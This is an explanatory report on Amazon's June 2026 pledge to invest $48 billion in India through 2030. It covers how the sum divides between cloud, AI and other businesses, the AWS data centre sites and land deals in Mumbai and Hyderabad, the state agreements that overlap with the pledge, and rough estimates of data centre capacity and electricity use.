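# Amazon's $48 billion investment pledge to India, June 2026

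## The announcement of June 2026 and how the $48 billion divides

Amazon plans to invest $48 billion in its businesses in India between 2026 and 2030. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced the sum in New Delhi on 25 June 2026, the day he met India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Amazon had already promised $35 billion of this in December 2025, and Jassy added $13 billion for data centres and the cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI) services that run in them.

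Amazon's corporate site dates the announcement to 25 June 2026. V and Khushi (2026) reported it for Reuters the same day in *Amazon to invest additional $13 billion in India cloud, AI*, and the prime minister's website reproduces a post of that date in which Modi welcomed the investment (PMIndia, 2026). Some of the articles that spread the figure came out in July, so a reader could mistake the pledge for a July event. *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, appeared on 2 July. The Next Web's *Macron and Modi are winning the AI infrastructure race* (2026), from 4 July, paired Amazon's plan with a French data centre deal and credited both to the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Neither outlet had a new announcement to cover, and The Next Web itself placed the meeting in late June.

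### Amazon's businesses in India

The $48 billion is for all of Amazon's Indian businesses. The best known is the shopping site Amazon.in, which opened in 2013. It is a marketplace where independent sellers list their goods, and Amazon says it has more than 1.7 million sellers and over 100 million customers. The site relies on fulfilment centres, the warehouses where workers store and pack goods, and delivery stations, the local depots from which parcels go out to customers.

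In 2025 the company added Amazon Now, a quick-commerce service that delivers everyday goods within minutes from small warehouses near buyers. Jassy toured one of these warehouses on 24 June, the day before he met Modi. Amazon (2026) wrote in a running log of his visit that it plans to expand the service to more than 300 Indian cities.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power, storage and AI services to other organisations, including HDFC Bank and India's National Health Authority. AWS has two cloud regions in India, in Mumbai and Hyderabad. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area where customers can choose to keep their data and computing. Amazon also runs the streaming service Prime Video, which commissions Indian programmes from a base in Mumbai.

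### Pledges, investment and crores

Jassy announced a pledge, which is a company's public statement that it plans to invest a certain sum by a certain date. A pledge by itself does not oblige the company to invest the money.

Amazon has counted some running costs as investment in India. Accountants separate running costs, such as wages and electricity, from capital spending, which is money for lasting assets such as buildings, servers and warehouses. Amazon (2025) put its past investment at nearly $40 billion and noted that the sum included employees' pay as well as infrastructure.

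Amazon calculated the $48 billion by its own rules, and the figure is not comparable to official statistics on foreign direct investment (FDI), the money a foreign company puts into a business it controls in another country. For example, Amazon may well count the wages of its warehouse staff in India as investment, but if it pays them out of what Indian shoppers spend, no foreign capital has entered the country. Amazon does describe itself as the largest foreign investor in India, citing a report by the consultancy Keystone Strategy that drew on publicly available data.

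Indian sources usually state large rupee sums in crore, or tens of millions. In April 2026, for example, Amazon (2026) announced 2,800 crore rupees for its delivery network and the welfare of the people who work in it. That is 28 billion rupees, which the company converted to about $300 million, at roughly 93 rupees to the dollar. At the same rate, $48 billion is about 450,000 crore rupees.

### Working out the division

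Amazon pledged $35 billion in December and added $13 billion in June, for a total of $48 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030. Amazon published all three figures.

Amazon also said that over $21 billion of the $48 billion is for AI and cloud infrastructure. All of the $13 billion added in June goes there, so the December plan must already have included about $8 billion for it, although Amazon gave no cloud share at the time. The other $27 billion or so, which covers everything else from warehouses to television series, did not change in June. The addition raised cloud and AI from roughly 23% of the plan to roughly 44%.

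An older plan offers a rough check on the $8 billion. In May 2023, AWS expected its investment in India to reach $16.4 billion by 2030, according to Amazon's *AWS's long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores*. It had invested $3.7 billion of that between 2016 and 2022, which left $12.7 billion for the eight years from 2023 to 2030, or about $1.6 billion a year. Five years at that pace come to $7.9 billion. The match may be a coincidence, since AWS never promised to spend in equal yearly amounts, but it suggests that the December 2025 plan added little to the existing cloud programme and that the main increase for cloud came in June.

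The largest number in the announcement, a cumulative investment of over $88 billion from 2010 to 2030, adds past spending to the new pledge. Subtracting the $48 billion pledge leaves about $40 billion for the years up to the end of 2025. This matches Jassy's separate statement to reporters on 25 June that Amazon had invested $40 billion in India since 2010, reported in the news agency ANI's *Amazon Invests $48 Billion in India by 2030* (2026).

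| Sum | Years | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $35 billion | 2026–2030 | All Indian businesses | Published December 2025 |
| $13 billion | To 2030 | Addition for AI and cloud | Published June 2026 |
| $48 billion | 2026–2030 | All Indian businesses | Published June 2026 |
| Over $21 billion | 2026–2030 | AI and cloud | Published June 2026 |
| About $8 billion | 2026–2030 | AI and cloud money in the December plan | Subtraction only: 21 − 13 |
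| About $27 billion | 2026–2030 | Everything except AI and cloud | Subtraction only: 48 − 21 |
| Over $88 billion | 2010–2030 | Past spending plus the pledge | Published June 2026 |
| About $40 billion | 2010–2025 | Past spending | Published, and also 88 − 48 |

The remainders are approximate because Amazon did not give exact figures. "Over $21 billion" could mean $21.9 billion, in which case the cloud money in the December plan would be nearly $9 billion and the sum for everything else about $26 billion. However, the December pledge was for "more than" $35 billion, and Jassy wrote "over" $48 billion in his statement, where the rest of the announcement has $48 billion flat. A larger total would raise the sum for other businesses. The cumulative figure is also inexact. Nearly $40 billion plus $48 billion is slightly less than $88 billion, yet Amazon wrote "over $88 billion". Rounding or spending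 in the last weeks of 2025 would explain the difference. None of this changes a result by much more than a billion dollars, but it would be a mistake to quote the $8 billion or the $27 billion as Amazon's own figures.

In June 2023, Jassy told Modi in Washington that Amazon would invest another $15 billion in India, bringing its total there to $26 billion by 2030, according to Reuters' *Amazon commits to $15 billion India investment*. Because the $40 billion and $48 billion add up to the full $88 billion, whatever Amazon had not spent of that $15 billion by the end of 2025 must be part of the $48 billion. Adding the two pledges together therefore counts some of the money twice.

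### How much of it is for AI

Amazon assigned $21 billion of its $48 billion pledge to AI and cloud, but the most common mistake about the pledge is to treat all of it as AI money. IANS did so when it reported, citing an analysis by One World Outlook, that global technology companies had committed nearly $80 billion to AI and cloud infrastructure in India. That total combines $48 billion from Amazon, $17.5 billion from Microsoft and $15 billion from Google, but only Amazon's pledge includes warehouses and parcel delivery. Counting only Amazon's AI and cloud spending, the three pledges come to about $53.5 billion, so the published total is about 50% too high.

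Headlines caused much of the confusion about how much of the $48 billion was for AI. EcomCrew, a trade blog for online sellers, called the $48 billion Amazon's "total AI investment" in India in the headline of *Amazon Commits Another $13 Billion to India*, but the post later noted that Amazon had not detailed how the money would divide among its businesses. The Next Web's July article similarly presented the $48 billion as a prize in a contest for AI data centres, then reported a few paragraphs later that $21 billion of it would fund AI and cloud. The morning after the announcement, Hsiao (2026), in *Amazon raises India bet to US$48 billion*, had correctly described the total as planned spending across all of Amazon's India businesses.

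"A fair amount of our investment is in our marketplace business," Jassy said in New Delhi, before adding that the extra $13 billion was for cloud and AI. By the subtraction above, more than half of the $48 billion lies outside cloud and AI. The other $21 billion is a single figure for "AI and cloud", so not all of it is for AI. A data centre in Mumbai can run a bank's records as well as a language model, and Amazon has published nothing that would let an outsider separate spending on AI from spending on other cloud services.

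A less common error comes from the word "incremental". Jassy said that Amazon was raising its plan from $35 billion "to an incremental USD 48 billion", and ANI ran a headline about an incremental $48 billion over the next four years. A quick reader could take that to mean $48 billion on top of the $35 billion, or $83 billion in all. Jassy meant that the $48 billion comes on top of the $40 billion Amazon had already invested. The increase over the December plan of $35 billion was $13 billion. The period is also five calendar years rather than four, although almost half of the first had passed when he spoke.

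### The scale of the money

Spread evenly over five years, $48 billion is $9.6 billion a year, of which about $4.2 billion is for cloud and AI. Amazon invested some $40 billion in India from 2010 to 2025, an average of $2.5 billion a year, so it plans to invest at almost four times its past rate. The increase in cloud investment looks even larger. AWS invested $3.7 billion between 2016 and 2022, or a little over $500 million a year, which is about an eighth of the new average for cloud and AI, although it had only its Mumbai region to pay for during most of that period.

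These sums are modest beside Amazon's worldwide spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, published in Fortune at the end of October, put the company's expected capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion. India's yearly average of $9.6 billion is a little over 4% of that, and the cloud part alone is about 2%. The cloud percentage is probably the better guide to India's place in Amazon's AI expansion, because most of the $220 billion is also for data centres. The comparison is imperfect because the worldwide figure also includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

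When Jassy spoke in New Delhi, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion worldwide in 2026, as it had announced in February. The India pledge averages just under 5% of that per year. In July, weeks after promising India $13 billion more over five years, Amazon raised its worldwide plan for 2026 alone by $20 billion, to $220 billion. That is $92 billion more than its capital spending of $128 billion in 2025, an increase nearly twice the entire India pledge.

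These ratios are only rough, and they probably overstate India's share, because the $220 billion is capital spending while the $48 billion may include running costs, as Amazon's earlier Indian totals did. AWS said in 2023 that its $3.7 billion covered both building and operating its Mumbai data centres. The $300 million that Amazon announced in April 2026 as part of its $35 billion plan pays for delivery workers' health insurance and rest stops as well as for buildings. EcomCrew wrote that long-term commitments of this kind usually combine capital and running costs. If, for illustration, a quarter of the $48 billion went on wages and other running costs, the capital part would be $7.2 billion a year and India's share of the worldwide total would be closer to 3%.

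### Amazon's wording and the missing schedule

In the body of its June announcement, Amazon wrote that it "plans to invest" a total of $48 billion, and it described the $13 billion as a plan too. Jassy's quoted statement is firmer: "We are investing over $48 billion in the coming five years". Amazon used "pledged" only for its targets on jobs, exports and AI education, and its log of Jassy's visit called the $88 billion a "total commitment". "Plans to invest" is the most exact description of the money, because none of these phrases obliges Amazon to invest it.

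Amazon wrote that its cumulative investments in India from 2010 to 2030 "stand at over $88 billion". The present tense is odd, because more than half of that sum was still planned spending for a period that had begun less than six months earlier. The remaining $40 billion is a better figure for comparing Amazon's record with another company's.

Amazon published no yearly schedule and no breakdown of the $48 billion beyond the cloud figure, so the averages of $9.6 billion and $4.2 billion are arithmetic, not forecasts. Spending could be very uneven, since a company building data centres pays for land, construction and servers at different times. The closest thing to a timetable covers only 2026, when Amazon plans to add more than 20 fulfilment centres and over 100 delivery stations. Those can be checked at the end of the year. The cloud money has no milestone before 2030, and a shortfall in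 2027 or 2028 would be hard for outsiders to see.

On the day of the announcement, The Next Web's *Amazon to invest an extra $13bn in Indian cloud and AI* (2026) warned that companies often revise large pledges of this length when conditions change. In July the outlet was more confident, writing of India's technology deals in general that the country "has signed contracts with specific timelines". That may be true of other companies' projects, but Amazon mentioned no contract in its announcement, and the only date it gave for the $48 billion was 2030. The June warning fits Amazon's pledge better, though Amazon's revisions in India since 2023 have so far all been upward.

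### Timeline, 2023 to 2030

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | AWS announces a plan to invest $12.7 billion in Indian cloud infrastructure by 2030. |
| June 2023 | Jassy meets Modi in Washington and promises a further $15 billion across all businesses by 2030, a sum that includes the AWS plan. |
| 10 December 2025 | Amazon pledges more than $35 billion through 2030 at its Smbhav Summit in New Delhi. |
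| 23 April 2026 | Amazon announces about $300 million for its Indian delivery network and workers' welfare, as part of the $35 billion. |
| 25 June 2026 | Jassy meets Modi in New Delhi. Amazon adds $13 billion for AI and cloud, which makes $48 billion for 2026 to 2030. |
| July 2026 | Amazon raises its worldwide capital spending plan for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion. |
| End of 2030 | The period of the $48 billion pledge ends. |

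## What more than $21 billion for cloud and AI would buy

Amazon plans to spend this money on the two cloud regions it already runs in India. In its June announcement, Amazon said it would expand data centre capacity in Mumbai and Hyderabad, and named no third region. The only new regions on AWS's list, *Regions and Availability Zones*, are in Saudi Arabia and Chile. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics has reported plans for Local Zones in Chennai and Bengaluru, but these are extensions of an existing region that put some computing closer to users.

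### How a cloud region works

An AWS region has at least three availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and physical security, so a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others running. The zones are many kilometres apart but all within 100 km of each other, and dedicated fibre-optic lines connect them.

The short distances let a customer keep identical copies of its data in two places. A bank, for example, can record each payment in two zones and complete it only after both confirm. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a message sent over 100 km and its reply together take about one millisecond.

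AWS vice-president Prasad Kalyanaraman told the AWS Summit in Bengaluru in April 2026 that both Indian regions have three zones, according to Deccan Herald. He added that India is one of only six countries with more than one AWS region. CloudPrice, an independent price tracker, lists the two regions as 620 km apart on its page *Asia Pacific (Mumbai)*. A company in Mumbai can therefore keep a backup out of reach of a local flood without sending its data abroad. Amazon has not said whether it will open more zones or add buildings to the existing ones.

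Cooling takes a large share of the electricity. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness, the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computers use. AWS's *India Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the 2025 average at 1.40 in Mumbai and 1.43 in Hyderabad, down from 1.44 and 1.50 in 2023. At 1.40, a data centre draws 1.4 megawatts from the grid for every megawatt its computers use, and most of the difference goes on cooling. AWS cools its halls with outside air when the weather allows, and on hotter days it first cools that air by evaporating water into it.

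### Why customers want a region in India

Some customers have to keep their data in India. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, has required payment companies to store their payment data there since 2018. AWS says such requirements may apply in finance, healthcare and the public sector, according to eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India*, though they vary by organisation.

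AI makes this harder, because a customer's data has to travel to wherever the model runs. A hospital that stores its records in Mumbai could still send one abroad each time it asked a model to summarise it. In August 2026 AWS offered a way to avoid this for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026), the service shares requests between data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad and sends none outside India. That requires spare computing power in both cities, and providing it is one practical use for the new money.

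A nearby region also shortens delays. A signal's round trip from Mumbai to AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates, some 1,900 km away, takes at least 19 milliseconds. The round trip to Virginia, where AWS has its oldest region, takes at least 130 milliseconds. Actual times are longer because cables do not run in straight lines. An app that makes ten requests to Virginia one after another would wait more than a second. This matters a good deal for payments and shopping, but much less for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer. Reducing delay is therefore a fairly weak reason to run AI models in India when no rule requires it.

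Indian customers pay little or nothing extra for local computing. On a common basket of servers, CloudPrice ranks Mumbai as the fifth cheapest of 36 AWS regions, 2.3% above the cheapest. But Mumbai offers only 858 of the 1,424 server types that AWS rents out.

### What Amazon says customers will get

In its announcement, Amazon named Trainium chips, the Bedrock service, and two software tools, Kiro and Quick. Customers in India could use some version of each before June 2026. The money would mainly add capacity, and perhaps newer chips.

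Trainium is Amazon's own AI chip, an alternative to the chips it buys from Nvidia. Customers use it to train and run models. The third generation became generally available in December 2025, in servers that link up to 144 chips. AWS (2025) says these servers have up to 4.4 times the computing performance and four times the energy efficiency of the second generation.

Customers in India may not be able to rent Trainium3, which AWS presented at the Bengaluru summit. cloudonaut's *Worldwide availability of EC2 instance types*, an independent list of the servers in each AWS region, shows first-generation Trainium in Mumbai, none in Hyderabad and no second generation in either. The list is undated and probably predates June 2026, since it lacks Nvidia servers that AWS added in Mumbai that month. Amazon wrote in its announcement that both regions give customers access to Trainium. It may have installed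 some in Hyderabad since the list appeared, or meant indirect access through other services. It did not specify which generation the $13 billion would pay for, and the first and third differ greatly.

Amazon Bedrock lets customers use AI models from several companies without managing any servers. When a customer sends a request, Bedrock runs the model and returns the answer. Engineers call this inference, as opposed to training, in which a developer builds the model. Bedrock was available in India well before the pledge. On 20 April 2026, AWS (2026) announced that a partner, SHI India, would help government departments, start-ups and universities use it under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. The deal also covered SageMaker, a service for training and customising models. The two OpenAI models arrived on Bedrock in India eight weeks after the pledge.

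Kiro is a tool for writing software. Amazon (2025) describes Kiro's autonomous agent as "a virtual developer" for a team. Quick is an assistant for office work that searches a company's documents and data, builds charts and automates routine tasks. Amazon wrote in June that developers and office workers across India were already using both. Of the four products, these two have the weakest connection to the new buildings, because customers reach them over the internet and a user in India does not necessarily depend on a data centre there.

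AWS has also been installing Nvidia's chips in India, although Amazon did not list them among the benefits. On 16 June 2026, nine days before the pledge, AWS began renting out servers in Mumbai with eight Nvidia Blackwell chips each (AWS, *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in the Asia Pacific (Mumbai)*, 2026). On 28 August it began offering servers in Hyderabad with Blackwell Ultra, a newer version of the chip. These servers have about 1.5 times the memory of the Blackwell ones (AWS, 2026). This was a bigger change for Hyderabad, where cloudonaut had listed no servers with specialised AI chips of any make. AWS almost certainly ordered the Mumbai machines before Jassy met Modi, so they are evidence that an expansion was already under way.

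### An estimate of capacity

Operators measure a data centre by the power its computers can draw, in megawatts. Amazon did not give this figure with its pledge, or say what it pays for buildings in India or for AI servers. The estimate below therefore uses assumed round costs, not quoted prices. It is more useful for showing how much the result depends on what goes into the buildings than for predicting what Amazon will build.

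Suppose a data centre building in India costs $7 million per megawatt, including electrical and cooling equipment but not computers. If Amazon spent the whole $13 billion on such buildings, it would get about 1,860 megawatts.

AI servers cost far more than the space they occupy. A server with eight Blackwell chips draws roughly 14 kilowatts at full load, so about 70 of them use a megawatt. If each costs $430,000, the servers come to about $30 million per megawatt, and the building brings the total to $37 million. At that price, $13 billion would buy about 350 megawatts, less than a fifth of the first result. Data centers with that capacity would hold nearly 200,000 chips and, at Mumbai's average efficiency, draw about 490 megawatts from the grid.

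| Assumed cost per megawatt | What it covers | Estimate for $13 billion | Estimate for $21 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Building only, low cost | 2,600 MW | 4,200 MW |
| $7 million | Building only | 1,860 MW | 3,000 MW |
| $10 million | Building only, high cost | 1,300 MW | 2,100 MW |
| $25 million | Building and AI servers, low cost | 520 MW | 840 MW |
| $37 million | Building and AI servers | 350 MW | 570 MW |
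| $50 million | Building and AI servers, high cost | 260 MW | 420 MW |

The estimates for fully fitted buildings are more realistic, because AWS rents out computing and needs servers in its buildings to earn revenue. It will also install many ordinary servers, which cost less per megawatt than AI servers and would raise the total capacity somewhat. Running costs, which AWS counted in its earlier Indian investment, would reduce it. If they took up a quarter of the $13 billion, the 350 megawatts would fall to about 260.

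One large contract offers a loose check on these assumptions. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years and secured up to 5,000 megawatts of capacity, Deccan Herald reported. That is at least $20 million per megawatt. AWS has to recover its costs from customers, so $37 million per megawatt looks high by comparison. The gap may be partly because the contract relies heavily on Trainium chips, which probably cost Amazon less than Nvidia's. The true price could also be well above $20 million per megawatt, because the published figures are a minimum for spending and a maximum for capacity.

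If Amazon could build and equip data centres in India for $20 million per megawatt, the $13 billion would buy 650 megawatts, about an eighth of the capacity that Anthropic alone secured.

### The $12.7 billion plan of 2023

In May 2023, AWS planned to invest $12.7 billion (105,600 crore rupees) in India by 2030, which it described as an investment in cloud infrastructure (AWS, 2023). On 4 December 2025, Amazon repeated the figure and said the plan was on track, but described it as an investment in "cloud and AI infrastructure" (Amazon, 2025). Since the figure was the same, the AI label alone is not evidence of extra money.

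AWS converted the 2023 plan's 105,600 crore rupees at about 83 rupees to the dollar. At the 2026 rate of roughly 93, the same amount is only $11.4 billion, and the new $21 billion is about 195,000 crore rupees. The increase therefore looks larger in rupees than in dollars. In dollars, the new yearly average is about 2.6 times that of the 2023 plan.

Amazon made its $35 billion pledge six days after repeating the $12.7 billion figure. By subtraction, the pledge included roughly $8 billion for cloud and AI. Sandeep Dutta, AWS's head for India and South Asia, cited the $35 billion at the Bengaluru summit in April 2026. Deccan Herald's report of the event did not mention the $12.7 billion, so it does not clarify how the two plans fit together.

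The $8 billion may be what AWS had left to spend from its 2023 plan. Amazon's wording in June supports at least part of this. It called the $21 billion its total AI and cloud investment plan for 2026 to 2030, and the 2023 plan also ran to 2030. If that plan still stood, the $21 billion should include whatever AWS had not spent by the end of 2025. Amazon described $13 billion of the total as additional, so the unspent money should be in the other $8 billion. It could account for all of that sum, or Amazon could have added some new cloud money in December.

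To have exactly $8 billion left, AWS must have spent $4.7 billion from 2023 to 2025. In a statement about breaking ground on another data centre in Hyderabad, Amazon said it had invested more than $1.3 billion in that region by the end of 2025. AWS would then have spent about $3.4 billion in Mumbai, or $1.1 billion a year. That is roughly double the average of $530 million a year it spent there between 2016 and 2022, which is plausible given how fast demand for computing grew.

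Other rates of spending in Mumbai give different answers:

- At the old rate of $530 million a year, AWS would have had about $9.8 billion left. This is more than the $8 billion can hold, even if "over $21 billion" means nearly $22 billion.
- At three times the old rate, it would have had about $6.6 billion left, and Amazon would have added some $1.4 billion in December.

Amazon appears to have published no figure for its Mumbai spending after 2022, so outsiders cannot tell which of these cases is correct. The Hyderabad figure is also imperfect, because that region opened in November 2022 and some of the $1.3 billion was probably spent before the plan began.

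Press reports do not resolve the question. DhanamOnline's *Amazon announces $35 billion India investment, doubling Microsoft’s pledge*, reprinted from the business newspaper Mint, seems to count the $12.7 billion as part of the $35 billion. But it also presents the $12.7 billion as new in December 2025, when that plan was two and a half years old, so it is weak evidence of how the sums relate. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported that the December money would go to the cloud business and e-commerce, which does not show how much of the cloud part was new.

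Data Center Dynamics described $8.3 billion for the Mumbai region as part of AWS's $12.7 billion national plan from 2023, which leaves $4.4 billion for Hyderabad. But it also cited reports of a $6.95 billion plan for Hyderabad from January 2025. The two regional sums total $15.25 billion, about $2.5 billion more than the national plan. Either AWS's plans had already exceeded the 2023 figure before the December pledge, or the Hyderabad money covers a longer period.

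The $8 billion is most likely the unspent part of the $12.7 billion, since the arithmetic fits well, but neither Amazon nor any other source has confirmed this. If so, the $13 billion from June 2026 is the only new cloud money since May 2023, and AWS's planned investment for 2023 to 2030 comes to $25.7 billion. Adding the $12.7 billion to the $21 billion would then count $8 billion twice, giving $33.7 billion.

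## The data centre sites in Mumbai and Hyderabad

Amazon has not divided the $21 billion for cloud and AI between its two Indian regions. AWS has, however, made investment agreements with the two state governments. Its agreement with Maharashtra, whose capital is Mumbai, is for $8.3 billion. Its first agreement with Telangana, whose capital is Hyderabad, was for 60,000 crore rupees, and a later one was for $7 billion. These sums overlap with one another and with the $48 billion.

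### Mumbai

AWS opened its Mumbai region in 2016. The region has three availability zones, but AWS does not publish how many buildings they contain. *‘Dirty Energy Empire’* (Sushmita, 2025), an investigation for the journalism organisation SourceMaterial, counted 16 data centres in the city using leaked Amazon records from 2024. Outside the United States, Amazon usually rents whole buildings or shares them with other companies, so many of the 16 probably do not belong to it.

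More recently, Amazon has been buying land to build on. In late 2022 it bought a large plot at Balkum in Thane, a city just north-east of Mumbai, according to *Amazon* in the data centre directory Baxtel. It also took an 18-year lease in the suburb of Powai, according to Entrepreneur India's *Amazon India Acquires Prime Land for Hyperscale Data Centre in Mumbai* (2024). At Palava, further out, Amazon has bought two plots from the developer Lodha. According to the property data firm CRE Matrix, the second purchase was registered on 26 May 2026, a month before Jassy met Modi.

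| Site | Deal | Date | Area | Price in rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balkum, Thane | Purchase | Late 2022 | 54 acres | 1,870 crore |
| Powai | 18-year lease | 2023 | 4 acres | 562 crore in rent |
| Palava | Purchase | November 2024 | 38.2 acres | 450 crore |
| Palava | Purchase | May 2026 | 10.6 acres | 125 crore |

Data Center Dynamics reported that Amazon may build about 386,000 square metres of floor space on the first Palava plot. Both Palava plots sold for the same price per acre, about 11.8 crore rupees, although the purchases were 18 months apart. This suggests the two companies settled the terms of the second sale well before the June pledge, though it could be a coincidence. StartupTalky's *Amazon Expands Data Center Footprint, Buys 10.6 Acres in MMR* gives the second plot's price as 125.13 crore rupees, or about $13 million. Land is a small part of the cost of a data centre,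 and the three purchases together come to roughly 3% of the $8.3 billion that AWS plans to invest in Maharashtra.

AWS and the state government exchanged a signed memorandum of understanding for that sum on 22 January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Such a memorandum states what the parties intend to do and normally doesn't legally bind them to do it. Amazon (2025) wrote that AWS "plans to invest" the money by 2030 and confirmed that it is part of the 2023 national plan. The first three years of that eight-year plan came before the period covered by the $48 billion pledge. Maharashtra's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, welcomed AWS's "decision to set up its operations" around Mumbai, although AWS had already run a cloud region there for more than eight years.

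The main project in 2026 is at Balkum. Baxtel lists it as opening in 2027 and expanding through 2028. India Today put the investment at around 47,000 crore rupees, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India* (2026). That is about $5 billion, nearly a quarter of the $21 billion, although some of it, such as the price of the land, predates 2026.

Hundreds of residents demonstrated against the project outside the site on 18 July 2026 (Free Press Journal, *Amazon Defends Balkum Hyperscale Data Centre As Thanekars Demand Its Relocation*, 2026). They want Amazon to build in an industrial zone or technology park instead, and one resident said the site was 40 metres from her neighbours' bedroom windows. Amazon replied that it has all the required approvals, including tree-felling permits from the Thane Municipal Corporation, and that its environmental impact documents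 have been on PARIVESH, the government's environmental clearance portal, from the start.

In mid-October the state government appointed a committee led by Anil Kakodkar, a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, to study the project's effects. On 24 October the opposition politician Aditya Thackeray asked Fadnavis to pause the project until the committee reports (Shrivastava, 2026, *Aditya Thackeray Seeks Stay On Amazon Data Centre*). His request implies that the state had not halted it by then. The committee is the most serious known obstacle to any part of the cloud pledge, because a long delay at Balkum could push a large amount of spending beyond 2030. Amazon could still meet its national target by spending more at Palava or in Hyderabad.

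### Hyderabad

AWS opened its Hyderabad region in November 2022. Deccan Herald reported that by January 2025 it had three sites operating there, built for around $1 billion. Amazon says it had invested more than $1.3 billion by the end of 2025, which implies that it invested roughly $300 million that year, though both totals are rounded.

AWS had earlier planned to invest $4.4 billion in Telangana, the remainder of the investment in its 2023 national plan. In January 2025, Telangana's chief minister, Revanth Reddy, met AWS executives in Davos and secured a much larger pledge of 60,000 crore rupees. Deccan Chronicle's *CM Revanth Reddy to Lay Foundation Stone for ₹60,000-Crore Amazon Data Centre* (2026) describes this as an "in‑principle commitment". AWS also asked for more land, and the state agreed to help.

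AWS and Telangana signed a framework agreement at the state's summit on 8 and 9 December 2025. AWS will invest $7 billion over 14 years under the agreement, according to *AWS Invests $7B in Telangana Data Center Expansion*, a PTI report carried by Rediff. This was the Davos sum in dollars, since 60,000 crore rupees was worth about $7 billion at the January 2025 exchange rate, but the official release called it "newly announced". Amazon made its $35 billion national pledge on 10 December, and a reader of both announcements could easily have taken them for separate money.

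A framework agreement sets general terms for later, more specific contracts. It is firmer than a commitment in principle, but how far it binds AWS depends on its terms. Rediff's report mentions no penalty if AWS invests less and no target for any year before the final one. In return for the investment, the state promised infrastructure support and help with official procedures.

The agreement's length matters more than its legal form, because only about five of its fourteen years, which run from December 2025 to late 2039, fall within the pledge. Spread evenly, $7 billion comes to $500 million a year, or $2.5 billion by the end of 2030. The older plan of $4.4 billion over eight years averaged slightly more, at $550 million a year. The regional plans reported in early 2025 added up to more than the national plan because the Hyderabad money extends well past 2030.

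Telangana has signed many such memorandums with data centre companies, adding up to 11 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to W.Media's *Telangana reveals plans to build a 1,500-acre data center city* (2026). Hyderabad had 859 megawatts in 2025, and the market research firm Mordor Intelligence expects about 4,640 by 2032. Even that optimistic forecast is well under half of the planned capacity.

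Telangana's industrial land agency sold Amazon 48 acres in Hyderabad Pharma City, an area intended for drug manufacturing, giving the company a firmer stake in the state. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, criticised the deal in a report covered by PropNewsTime's *Telangana's land allotment to Amazon in Pharma City flagged by CAG* (April 2026). The auditor argued that a data centre would employ fewer people than factories, and that by selling the land outright the agency may have weakened its power to reclaim it if Amazon did not build. The state government replied that the allotment followed an existing framework agreement and would not affect the wider aims of Pharma City. The auditor's second point is stronger, because Amazon's ownership of the land is much more secure than the state's hold over Amazon's future spending.

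On 15 July 2026, AWS broke ground on another data centre near Hyderabad, in Bharat Future City, a new urban area that the state is developing. Anurag Khilnani, who directs AWS's data centre construction, said the state's support had been "essential to fast-tracking" its work in Hyderabad. Amazon's announcement did not include the building's cost, capacity or opening date. At the ceremony, Reddy invited Amazon to raise its investment in Telangana to 100,000 crore rupees by 2034 and said the state would hold a monthly meeting on the company's projects, according to the news site The News Minute. Amazon has not promised the larger investment.

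### Why the state sums cannot be added to the $48 billion

Adding every announcement together gives about $70 billion: $48 billion nationally, $8.3 billion in Maharashtra, and two announcements of $7 billion in Telangana. But this total counts some spending more than once. For example, The News Minute counts the new building in Bharat Future City as part of the 60,000 crore rupees from Davos, and Amazon counts the same building as part of both the $21 billion and the $48 billion.

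| Date | State | Sum | Form | Overlap with 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2025 | Maharashtra | $8.3 billion by 2030 | Signed memorandum | Partial: belongs to a plan that began in 2023 |
| January 2025 | Telangana | 60,000 crore rupees | Commitment in principle | Same money as the next row |
| December 2025 | Telangana | $7 billion over 14 years | Signed framework agreement | About 5 of the 14 years |

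The state agreements are also too small to account for the whole $21 billion. Even if AWS had spent none of its 2023 plan by the end of 2025, and then spent all of it and the $7 billion for Telangana by 2030, the total would be only $19.7 billion.

A more realistic figure is much lower. If AWS spent about $3.4 billion in Mumbai from 2023 to 2025, as the previous section estimated, $4.9 billion of its Maharashtra commitment remained for the pledge period. Telangana's agreement adds $2.5 billion if the spending is spread evenly, for a total of $7.4 billion. It is unclear whether that agreement replaced the older $4.4 billion plan or added to it. If it added to it, about $3.1 billion more would remain to be spent in Hyderabad, bringing the total to $10.5 billion. Either way, half or more of the $21 billion is not covered by any known state agreement. Amazon could put that money in whichever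 region offers land, power and permits soonest, which gives both states a reason to compete for it.

### Electricity and coal

Amazon's data centres in Mumbai used 624,518 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, according to the leaked records that Sushmita obtained. That is an average draw of about 71 megawatts. If the $13 billion from June pays for 350 megawatts of AI computing, as estimated in the previous section, the new data centres would draw about 490 megawatts from the grid at full load, although part of that would be in Hyderabad.

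AWS has made its Indian data centres more efficient, but the savings are small beside this growth. Improvements in power usage effectiveness from 2023 to 2025 cut the electricity needed for the same work by just under 5% in Hyderabad and just under 3% in Mumbai. If AWS had doubled its computing in Hyderabad over those two years, its electricity use there would still have risen by about 90%. These efficiency figures cover only data centres that AWS operates, and may leave out space it rents in other companies' buildings. Shaolei Ren, a computing researcher at the University of California, Riverside, told SourceMaterial that shared facilities tend to be less efficient.

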